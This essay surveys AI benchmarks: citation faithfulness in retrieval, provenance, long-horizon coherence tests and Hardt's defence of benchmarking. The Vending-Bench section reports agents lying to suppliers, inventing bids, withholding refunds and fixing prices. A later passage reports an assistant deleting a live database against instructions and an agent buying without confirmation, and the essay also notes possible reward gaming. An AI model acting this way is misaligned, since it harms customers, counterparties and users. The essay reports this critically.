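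Whether an answer came from the source it cites hardly matters to a user who only wants to confirm that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It matters more for a medical or legal question, where the sources are complex and the user may rely on the citation to learn what the answer was based on. If the cited study is later withdrawn, the user may assume that the answer no longer has a basis, even though it never depended on the study. A model that looks for matching words may also cite the wrong document, such as one that mentions Berlin only for its nightlife.

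ALCE's measures can't detect post-rationalisation by themselves. In an experiment described in *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), two large models wrote answers with citations. The researchers then removed the citations and had a smaller model add new ones to the finished text. Citation F1 was 59.7% with Llama 3.1 70B's own citations and 59.8% with the added ones. For Mixtral 8x22B, the scores were 62.3% and 61.0%. The added citations had slightly lower recall and higher precision.

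Both of those models had seen the passages before they wrote their answers. When Gao, Yen and colleagues had ChatGPT answer without any passages and attached the best-matching passage afterwards, citation recall fell from 73.6% to 26.7%. Correctness fell only from 40.4% to 38.3%, so a benchmark that scored only the answers would have shown little difference. Citation scores can therefore show when the available sources don't support an answer, but when the sources do support it, the scores can't show whether the model used them.

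The same uncertainty affects studies of commercial products. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the British think tank IPPR analysed more than 2,500 links in AI answers to news questions. IPPR counted only links within the text, because those at the bottom might not have contributed to the answer.

### Moving a citation with four words

Researchers can test whether a model uses the passages it cites by planting words from its answer in another passage and checking whether the model then cites that passage. Wallat and colleagues did this with Command R+, a model designed to answer from retrieved documents. In runs where the original statement reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time if it had previously retrieved but not cited that passage, 55% if it had already cited the passage for something else, and 12%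 if the passage was random.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, and also measured how often a model cited the passage without the planted words. In their tests, the model always cited a passage again if it had already cited it for another sentence, even with nothing planted in it. Counting any citation of such a passage would therefore exaggerate the effect of the planted words, which makes the 55% figure from the earlier study hard to interpret.

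Their main test avoided this problem by using passages that the model had not cited for the sentence. In one case, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then took four words from the answer and added them to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

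Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, planted words moved the citation for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cited sentences. On a fourth set, based on other web text, the rate was 2.9%. Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, but the test measures how easily matching words can move a citation, not how many of the original citations were unfaithful. As they acknowledge, the altered passage contained the words of the claim, so a model that cited it may have been following the instruction to answer from the passages.

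They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers. If this training taught agents to rely on their sources, the agents' citations should have moved less often.

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
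| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The only statistically significant difference from the original model was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. The experiment could reliably detect differences of about 7 percentage points, so smaller improvements remain possible. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages, whereas in training they could run their own searches. Even so, training didn't penalize the agents for citing the wrong passage, and they did it about as often afterward as before.

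Khan and Bhuyan suggest making the planting test part of the reward and penalising a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. The test always put those words at the end of a passage, so developers would need to vary their position. Otherwise, a model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore the ends of passages.

### How to pad a citation score

Rewarding citation recall and precision directly can also teach a system to add obvious sentences that are easy to cite. Suppose the answer about the swimming pool gains four such sentences, like "The pool was in the town", each with one supporting citation. Recall rises from 3/4 to 7/8 and precision from 4/6 to 8/10. F1 rises from 71% to 84%, although the claim about most residents still has no adequate source.

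Extra citations can raise precision too. If the assistant adds two more passages that confirm the opening year, precision rises from 4/6 to 6/8. ALCE allows such repetition because people often cite several sources for an important claim, and readers may want more than one for medical advice.

In Wallat and colleagues' example of low-value citations, a user asked how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer cited two documents for the word "novel" and three for the title, which was already in the question, but none for the three months she spent in the coma. A measure that averages over all citations can give a good score without testing the fact the user asked for. ALCE is less vulnerable to this because it checks the whole sentence, but extra sentences can still raise its average.

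ALCE's other scores limit some shortcuts. A system that copies the best-matching passage and cites it gets nearly perfect citation scores, but it scores lower on fluency because the answer is unnaturally long. If it copies only the first two sentences, it scores lower on correctness because it leaves out too much.

Selecting for citation recall can also make citations better. When Gao, Yen and colleagues generated four answers per question and kept the one with the highest recall, recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8% and precision from 72.5% to 81.6%. Human reviewers also found the citations better, so the gain didn't come just from adding more of them. Correctness barely changed, going from 40.4% to 40.2%.

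### Provenance that ends with the session

Citations connect an answer to documents the system has been given. An assistant that works on a company's contracts for months has a harder task. Suppose it stores the liability limit from a contract in March, and an amendment changes the limit in June. In July, it should be able to trace the stored figure to a particular page of the original contract and recognise that the amendment replaced that figure.

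Bakkali and Merimi (2026), in *Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity*, checked ten benchmarks for document-reading systems against eight criteria, including whether documents arrive in sequence, whether later answers depend on earlier sessions, and whether provenance persists. None of the ten tested whether a system could, in a later session, still trace a stored conclusion to its source.

Most of these benchmarks record where information is located within a single session. FUNSD, a test of reading forms, marks boxes on the page, and PubTables-1M marks individual table cells. But the benchmarks don't link those locations to anything the system uses later.

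Such a connection is useful when a stored fact turns out to be wrong. If each document has a probability p of leading to an error that gets past the system's checks, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one stored error after k documents is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the system misreads 2% of documents and its checks miss a tenth of those errors. Each document then has a 0.2% chance of adding a stored error, and after 500 documents the chance of at least one is about 63%. With a provenance record, someone who finds the error can also find the summaries and conclusions that used it. The record also helps when a customer asks a company to erase their data, because deleting the original file doesn't remove the information from summaries made from it.

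Bakkali and Merimi argue that researchers don't build persistent systems because benchmarks don't reward them, and that benchmarks don't measure persistence because few such systems exist. This is plausible, but their audit can't establish the cause. They chose and coded the benchmarks themselves, and they propose their own to fill the gap. Many of the ten benchmarks were built to test how well a system reads a single document, so their lack of memory tests is unsurprising. The audit is good evidence about these ten but weaker evidence about agent benchmarks in general.

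### A correct memo with inconsistent documents behind it

A small experiment shows how a final document can hide broken lineage. In *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026), GPT-5.2 had to update a memo on whether a health system should expand remote appointments. The memo depended on other documents, including evidence summaries, criteria for the recommendation and, in one of the two tasks, an implementation plan.

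The researchers compared two ordinary agent set-ups with a system that keeps what they call execution lineage. The ordinary agents received the old memo and the current source materials, and one of them also learned what had changed. The lineage system stored the work as a graph that showed which documents each step used. It gave every step an identity:

identity of a step = hash(its specification, its inputs, the identities of the steps it depends on)

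A hash is a short code calculated from data, and in practice it changes whenever the data changes. The system reuses a step's stored document unless the step's identity has changed. Changing an input changes the identity of every later step that depends on it, so the system redoes only those steps.

In one task, somebody edited the criteria to require the expansion to be budget-neutral in its first year. The right response was to update the plan and the memo without changing the evidence summaries. In the other task, new material arrived about staff recruitment, which the memo didn't depend on, so the right response was to leave the memo unchanged. Each system attempted each task three times.

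| System | New criteria: memos that included the change | New criteria: consistency between the memo and the other documents | Unrelated update: memos left unchanged | Unrelated update: memos that included recruitment material |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent | 3 of 3 | 0.50 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Ordinary agent told what changed | 3 of 3 | 0.50 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lineage system | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

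After the criteria changed, every memo included the new requirement, so a scorer that read only the memo would have passed all three systems. But the ordinary agents' memos were only partly consistent with the documents behind them, so a colleague who later opened the implementation plan could find that it followed different rules.

This is a demonstration on two tasks, and both researchers work for a company, ThruWire. Only the lineage system received the map of dependencies, and it used two model calls for the new criteria, while the ordinary agents used one. An ordinary agent with the same map and instructions to update every affected document might have done much better. The lineage system was also slower after the criteria changed, taking 74 seconds compared with 31 to 39 for the ordinary agents, so a benchmark that scored the memo and the time would have ranked it last.

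### What an action log leaves out

Rosen and Rosen compare a history of prompts to logs, and execution lineage to the structure of a program. A log helps people understand what happened, but it doesn't by itself establish which documents depend on which. If an agent read six files before it wrote a plan, the log shows all six, even if the plan used only two.

Many harnesses record an agent's commands automatically, so an action log can exist even if nobody rewards the agent for keeping one. Some benchmarks, such as SABENCH, use these records as evidence when scoring the agent's actions, but they don't score whether the agent left a useful log for the user.

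In the customer records example, the harness might record that run A deleted 200 rows, while run B's own log also lists which record each duplicate was merged into. A benchmark could score that difference by picking a few merged records after the run and asking a clerk or a program to find the originals using only what the agent left behind.

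## Long-term coherence: work that must hold together

Long-term coherence means keeping goals, facts and earlier decisions consistent over many steps, sessions or revisions. Suppose an AI agent cleans a company's customer table every month, in a new session each time. In January it marks the duplicates as merged, in February it moves them to a separate table, and in March it deletes them. The active list is correct each time, so all three runs pass, but nobody can use the table to count how many records the company merged that quarter. A clerk who traces a merged record months later also depends on the agent having kept its log the same way throughout.

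Longer tasks wouldn't necessarily reveal this problem. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks and separates three things that researchers often confuse. A task is long-horizon if it takes many steps. A model has a long context if it can read a lot of text at once. A system has long-term memory if information from one step or session is still available in a later one. The paper defines an agent as coherent if its actions stay consistent with a single goal and plan, which can change along the way, instead of drifting or contradicting earlier commitments.

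An agent can complete a long task with inconsistent work. In a ten-hour programming job, it might store dates in three different formats and add code to convert between them wherever needed. If the final tests pass, the run gets full marks, but the next person who adds a feature has to deal with all three formats.

### How small errors add up

A common argument about long tasks is that if an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the job, its chance of getting through n steps is pⁿ. At 99% per step, that is 90% over 10 steps and 37% over 100.

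The calculation assumes that no error is ever repaired, which is rarely true of programming. An agent that misspells a variable name sees the program crash and can correct it. If the agent repairs a share c of its errors before they do any harm, the formula becomes:

chance of success = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))ⁿ

With 99% accuracy per step, the results are:

| Share of errors repaired | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
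| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs nine errors in ten can work about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Without repairs, an agent with 99% accuracy per step would need 99.9% to get the same benefit. The formula is still too simple, because it treats errors as independent and leaves out repairs that cause new errors.

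An agent has to notice an error before it can repair it. A crash is hard to miss, but a ledger with one wrong amount looks just like a correct one.

### Documents edited and edited back

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how such silent errors build up. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Every editing task has a second task that reverses it. For example, a model splits an organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. If it does both correctly, the result matches the original, so the scorer needs no answer key.

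Each edit takes place in a new session, so the model can't look back at the original. The main test chains ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. After each round trip, a program written for that type of document scores the result from 0 to 100% by comparing it with the original. For a recipe, the program ignores a change from 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg but deducts points for a change to 800 g.

The 19 models lost 50% on average by the end. The best three (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) lost about 25%. The next table compares the measured scores with the scores expected if every round trip preserved the same share as the first.

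| Model | Score after 2 edits | Predicted after 20 | Measured after 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |

All five did better than predicted, even though nobody was repairing their errors. One likely reason is that the damage was uneven. About 80% of the total loss came from round trips that each lost at least 10 points, and many runs had none. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one in 38% of its runs, and GPT-5.4 in 55%. When some documents stay almost intact and others are badly damaged, the average falls more slowly than if every document lost the same share each time.

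Rare, large failures are also harder to catch with an early check. Only 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had a large failure in the first round trip, so a user who checked only that round trip would miss most of the runs that went wrong later. Short tests can mislead someone choosing a model. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits, but Kimi K2.5 finished about 16 points ahead.

Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits for four models. GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7%, and all four models kept losing content, though the losses slowed. Giving four GPT models tools to read and write files and run code lowered their final scores by another 6 points on average. The tool setup was basic, so a better one might have helped.

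Python was the clear exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving the code almost perfectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached 98%, the researchers' threshold for being ready for delegated work, in only 11 of the 52 fields. Laban and colleagues connect their results to earlier findings that models do best in fields where a program can check the answer. That would fit the idea that models improve most where scoring is easy, but models also see a lot of Python in pretraining, and this study can't separate the two explanations.

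Few people convert a ledger and then ask to have it converted back, so a 25% loss isn't an estimate of the damage in ordinary office work. The newest models in the test date from March 2026. Progress has been fast, with GPT-4o scoring 14.7% after 20 edits and GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, scoring 71.5%.

### Agents that have to extend their own code

Software has to change, and an early design decision can make later changes easy or difficult. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this by making agents build on their own earlier work. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files. At the second checkpoint, the program must also support JavaScript and C++, so an agent that wrote its first version for Python alone has to rewrite much of it. Later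 checkpoints add searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and three more languages.

At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and the code it has already written, but no record of its earlier reasoning. It never sees the tests. A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes all the new tests and all those from earlier checkpoints, so an early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail.

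GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, solving 14.8% of the checkpoints, or 28.1% without the tests from earlier checkpoints. No model solved every checkpoint of any problem. Agents passed the core-feature tests at 64.6% of checkpoints at the start of a problem and 35.5% at the end, though the later checkpoints may also be harder in themselves.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. One measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known patterns of wasteful code. The other, structural erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity sits in a few tangled functions. It gives each function a mass:

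mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Here complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with every "if" and loop. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, and five with complexity 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and the small ones have 4 × √25 = 20 each, or 100 together. Erosion is 200/300, or about 0.67.

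That is close to the agents' average of 0.68, while 473 open-source Python projects averaged 0.34. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' attempts and 53% of the human projects. In one problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints because the agent kept adding nearly identical branches.

The paper also reports that erosion grows five times as fast per step in agents' code as in human code. This figure is less convincing, because an agent's step is a whole new set of features, while a human step is the gap between two commits sampled from a project's history.

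Instructions can make the code much cleaner. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average. But the share of checkpoints it solved also fell, from 14.8% (29 checkpoints) to 9.2% (18). GPT-5.4's share fell by 1.5 points, and GPT-5.3 Codex solved as many checkpoints as before. The figures without the prompt come from each model's best run, so luck may explain part of the drop. Even so, a developer who compared only these pass rates would have no reason to use the prompt.

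The cleaner code also did not help the agents pass later checkpoints, which is surprising if messy code is hard to extend. Each problem has only three to eight checkpoints, which may be too few for the mess to start causing failures. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that agents' code gets messier as they extend it, but weak evidence that the mess makes them fail.

### A simulated company and a notebook

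*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can stick to a plan after it can no longer see the conversation in which it made the plan. The agent runs a start-up for a simulated year, starting with $200,000. It chooses contracts, assigns eight employees to them and pays wages that rise with every completed contract. It can see only its last 20 turns and a scratchpad of its own notes, which stays visible throughout.

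About a third of the jobs on the market come from clients who at least triple the work once the agent has accepted, so the agent almost always misses the deadline and pays a penalty. These clients offer attractive fees, and nothing identifies them in advance. The agent has to recognise them from its own failures, write down their names and still follow the note months later. The score is the money left at the end of the year.

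The researchers ran 12 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 (from the Chinese company Zhipu AI) with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. According to the paper's conclusion, only three of the 12 models grew their starting capital, but in its detailed results five made a profit on average, and only those three did so consistently.

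The paper describes scratchpad use as the strongest predictor of success but reports no statistical test. In its figures, the rank correlation between how often the 12 models wrote notes and how much money they made is about 0.66, where 1 would mean the same order in both. But better models might take more notes and also make better decisions, and no model played without a scratchpad for comparison.

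Claude Sonnet 4.6 took notes often but finished with an average of only $103,000. In one run it wrote a correct formula for checking whether a job was feasible and a rule to do one task at a time, then accepted four tasks on the next turn without inspecting them. It averaged about seven simultaneous tasks over that whole run. Grok 4.20 noted that it had one month of money left, then took a job from a client whose jobs it had never completed successfully. Even Opus 4.6 accepted a contract from a client on its own blacklist.

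He and colleagues describe this as a gap between reasoning and execution. Sonnet may instead have been following an older instruction, given to every agent, to run several tasks at once when possible. That instruction contradicted the rule Sonnet had written for itself.

Showing the models more of the conversation didn't reliably help either. The researchers let four models see 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns. Three did best with 30 and one with 20, and all four did worse with more. This supports the distinction between context and coherence, since the agents had more of their own history available and used it less well.

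### A year of vending machines

Vending-Bench, from the start-up Andon Labs, inspired YC-Bench. In Vending-Bench, the agent runs a simulated vending machine business. According to He and colleagues, every model in the original test fell into loops of failure from which it rarely recovered. Some invented facts, and some made legal threats.

The current version is harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year, and must deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The agent's score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that each agent starts with $500 and that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens.

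Claude Opus 5 set a record in July 2026 with an average of $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, so the record is less than a fifth of that.

A high balance doesn't come from coherence alone. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, and broke agreements with rival agents in Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several agents compete. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier by claiming that a competitor had quoted a lower price. In the Arena, Fable 5 was also the only one of three models to propose fixing prices.

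Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors and no longer used their deceptive tactics, though it still joined price cartels, less often than they had. An agent that pays the refunds it owes can be perfectly consistent and still end the year with less money, so the lower balance should not be read as a loss of coherence. Honesty towards suppliers and customers affects the score only through the bank balance, which lying can increase.

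### Long jobs with one check at the end

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents much larger jobs, such as rewriting the Kubernetes server software in another programming language or building a working copy of Slack. The researchers estimate that each of the 20 tasks would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours. The agents have two to ten hours per task. The researchers tested 13 combinations of model and harness five times on every task, for a total of 1,300 runs, and every combination succeeded in fewer than 30% of its runs.

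Projects of this size require some coherence, because thousands of tests can fail if the parts don't fit together (the Kubernetes task alone has about 3,600). The run records also show agents getting stuck, including one that made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Among runs with Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 41.9% for those with the shortest streaks of identical calls to 3.2% for those with the longest. The repetition may not have caused these failures, since hard tasks could lead to both.

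The score still depends only on the finished software. In the shared open-source harness, 32% of tool calls repeated an earlier call from the same run, which took extra time but didn't lower the agent's score. Unlike in SlopCodeBench, the agent never has to add a feature afterwards. A Slack copy that stores messages in one tidy way could get the same score as a copy that stores them in four different ways.

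METR's time horizon has a similar limit. METR estimates how long each of its tasks would take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks can't measure longer horizons reliably.

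The 16 hours are the time a person would need for the work, and the agent may need much less. A 50% success rate is also low for work that others depend on. If an agent with a 16-hour horizon were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real failures don't follow this simple rule, but the example shows how much the horizon depends on the chosen success rate.

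Chen and colleagues call the growth of the horizon a measured trend rather than a law. They note that researchers disagree about whether tasks are comparable across generations of models, and whether the results carry over to messier work. A more basic problem for coherence is that each task is a separate job. The agent that merges customer records in February never has to deal with the results of its January work, so a model's horizon could double without any improvement in how well its work fits together across sessions.

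### Whether cost explains the gap

DELEGATE-52, SlopCodeBench, YC-Bench and Vending-Bench 2 now score long-term coherence, either directly or through its effects, and SWE-Marathon scores some of it. But these tests are recent, and most developers still compare models mainly on shorter tasks.

Part of the reason is that a single SWE-Marathon run can cost hundreds of dollars, and a full round of testing can cost tens of thousands. Desai and colleagues recommend it for occasional use on the strongest models and consider it unsuitable for routine checks during development.

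Long tests are also noisy. Each combination in SWE-Marathon had 100 runs, so a true success rate of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Two combinations that score a few points apart may be equally good. The error is larger for any claim about long tasks in general, because the 100 runs cover only 20 tasks. In YC-Bench, Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million over three runs but made only $750,000 in one of them.

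Other tests of coherence are cheap enough to run often. Running all 196 checkpoints of SlopCodeBench with GPT-5.5 cost about $296. A simulated year in YC-Bench cost $86 with Claude Opus 4.6 and less than $8 with GLM-5. A large AI company could afford to run these tests on every candidate model, so cost can't fully explain why coherence is so rarely a headline metric.

At least one of these tests has influenced what a developer publishes. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic discusses why the model did worse on Vending-Bench than Opus 4.7 and gives weak resistance to adversarial agents as one reason. Anthropic released the model anyway. It is less clear whether developers report results from the other tests at launch.

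Training is harder than testing because reinforcement learning needs many runs of each task. With GRPO, a group of eight runs at SWE-Marathon's average length would use about 218 million tokens, and with pass/fail rewards the agent would learn nothing if all eight failed. Across the papers they surveyed, Chen and colleagues find that a single result at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers add rewards for individual steps. Chen and colleagues warn that if the training rewards and the tests rely on the same idea of progress, the tests may miss flaws in the rewards.

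Round trips offer a reward that is easier to compute, since a program can check each one without an answer key. Laban and colleagues suggest using their 52 fields as training environments for this reason. They also point out that a model could cheat by leaving the document unchanged both times, which reconstructs it perfectly. The reward would therefore also have to check that the model made the edit.

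## Why the scores are worth keeping

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, agrees with the usual complaints about them in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he works. He writes that benchmarks do narrow research, invite gaming and give a distorted picture of what models can do. But AI has advanced mainly through competition on benchmarks, so in his view anyone who accepts that the progress is real must accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked.

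The success of benchmarks puzzles Hardt, who wrote a new book about them. According to statistical theory, a test set should stay locked away so that nobody can tune a model to it, but researchers put theirs online and used them thousands of times. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable. He attributes their success to the fact that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its accuracy figures are misleading.

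### A second test set for ImageNet

The main evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes that dominated image recognition in the 2010s. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, hired online workers to check the labels, and sampled 10,000 images. They then tested existing models on these images.

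| Model | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, new images | Rank, original | Rank, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress. The models' ranking hardly changed, and those that swapped places at the top had almost the same accuracy to begin with.

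A sample of 10,000 images has a margin of error of about one point, so chance can't explain the drop. Researchers might have tuned their models to the old images, or the new images might be harder. The newest models had the most opportunity for tuning, so if tuning were the cause, progress on the old images should have brought little progress on the new ones. The opposite happened. The results fit a straight line:

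new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

A model that improved from 70% to 80% on the old images therefore improved from about 57.5% to 68.6% on the new ones, a gain of 11.1 points. When Recht and colleagues used only the easiest of their new images, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, where each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of 1.69 points on the new one.

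This is strong evidence that a decade of competition on the same images had produced models that were also good at other images. But the new test used the same classes and labelling procedure as the old one, so it couldn't detect whether models had learned mistakes in the labels.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) examined that possibility by collecting better labels for the original images. Accuracy on the old labels correlated closely with accuracy on the new ones for the weaker half of the models, but less closely among the best. Several models agreed with the new labels more often than the old labels did. A ranking can be sound for years and become unreliable once models are about as accurate as the labels used to score them.

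### A deliberately different ImageNet

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether ImageNet ranked models well only because its makers had designed it so carefully. They built a dataset that matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but differs in almost every other way. They excluded every ImageNet class and chose unrelated ones. The images came from a huge crawl of the web, and a program picked those whose captions best matched the definition of each class. No person checked the labels.

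They then trained nine model designs from scratch on the new images, from AlexNet to much later ones, with the same tuning budget for each. Accuracy ranged from roughly 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. The nine designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by about the same proportion as it had there.

The result is less surprising than it sounds, because Salaudeen and Hardt chose designs that were each a notable advance, and large differences are easier to reproduce than the small gaps between rivals on a current leaderboard. They also mention earlier research where rankings carried over less well to small, old datasets. They warn against applying their conclusion to other uses of benchmarks, such as measuring how capable a model is.

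Careless labels do little damage to a ranking because random errors can narrow the gap between models without changing their order. Suppose two models sort pictures into two classes, one with 80% accuracy and the other with 70%, and a fifth of the labels in the answer key are wrong at random. The better model now appears to get 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% right and the other 62%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to six. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group has proved that when annotators are unreliable, the best way to rank models is to collect one noisy label for each item rather than several. Consistent bias in the answer key is a harder problem, because a model that shares the bias gains an unfair advantage.

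### Outsiders and unfashionable methods

A shared test can also settle an argument between people who don't trust each other. Quanta Magazine gives two examples. In 1987, DARPA's first benchmark for turning speech into text showed that the most advanced AI systems couldn't beat simple statistical methods, which people had called "dumb". In 2012, an eight-layer neural network easily beat its rivals on ImageNet and started the deep learning boom. Lotfi and colleagues blame benchmarks for turning researchers away from neural networks around 2000. If they are right, benchmarks held back a method that another benchmark later showed to be effective.

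Public tests also let people catch mistakes. Sakana's claim of kernels up to 100 times faster was discredited after an outsider inspected some of them. Recht and colleagues could rebuild ImageNet's test because its creators had documented their procedure, and they could run most of the models because other researchers had published the code.

It is less clear that unknown competitors still have much chance. A surprising score can still attract attention, and Hardt mentions the news that "David beat Goliath" on reasoning benchmarks, which shook stock markets. But he is also persuaded by the argument that benchmarks favour large technology companies. OpenAI reportedly spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score highly on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, and few universities could afford that.

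### What people would use instead

Without benchmarks, buyers and researchers would still have to compare AI systems, perhaps by watching demonstrations, reading testimonials or relying on the developer's private judgement.

A demonstration shows that a system can succeed, but not how often it does. If an agent completes a task 30% of the time, a company that records ten attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success to show. Testimonials have a similar problem, because the company chooses which customers to quote. A benchmark fixes the tasks in advance and counts the failures. Developers can still publish selectively, as they did on Chatbot Arena, but outsiders can run the test themselves when the model is available.

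*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence against relying on private judgement. It describes three products that failed in use after doing well in internal assessments. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. A chatbot run by New York City gave businesses illegal advice. These are anecdotes, and nothing suggests that public benchmarks would have predicted these failures. A test of accuracy might have missed all three. But when a test is public, people outside the company can point out what it misses.

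### Why language models are harder to rank

Hardt doubts that the ImageNet results carry over to language models. ImageNet's competitors generally trained on the same images, whereas language models train on collections of text that differ from one company to the next and are often secret, so one model may beat another simply because it was trained on more material relevant to the test.

Adding many multiple-choice questions to a model's training data is ordinary and often useful, and unlike training on leaked answers, it isn't cheating. But it distorts comparisons with models that have had less practice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. After giving all models the same practice, they found that many apparent cases of "emergence", in which an ability seems to appear suddenly as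 models grow, largely vanished. They argue that unequal practice may also explain why one family of models seems better than another.

People also now use one language model for many jobs, so benchmarks combine many tasks into one ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which each task is a voter and each model is a candidate. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system based on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of votes. The condition that benchmarks fail in practice is that adding a third model shouldn't change the order of the first two.

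Their example has nine tasks and three models, here called P, Q and R. The benchmark ranks each model by how often it beats another model on a task. Then someone adds a fourth model, S, which doesn't come first on any task.

| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after adding S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

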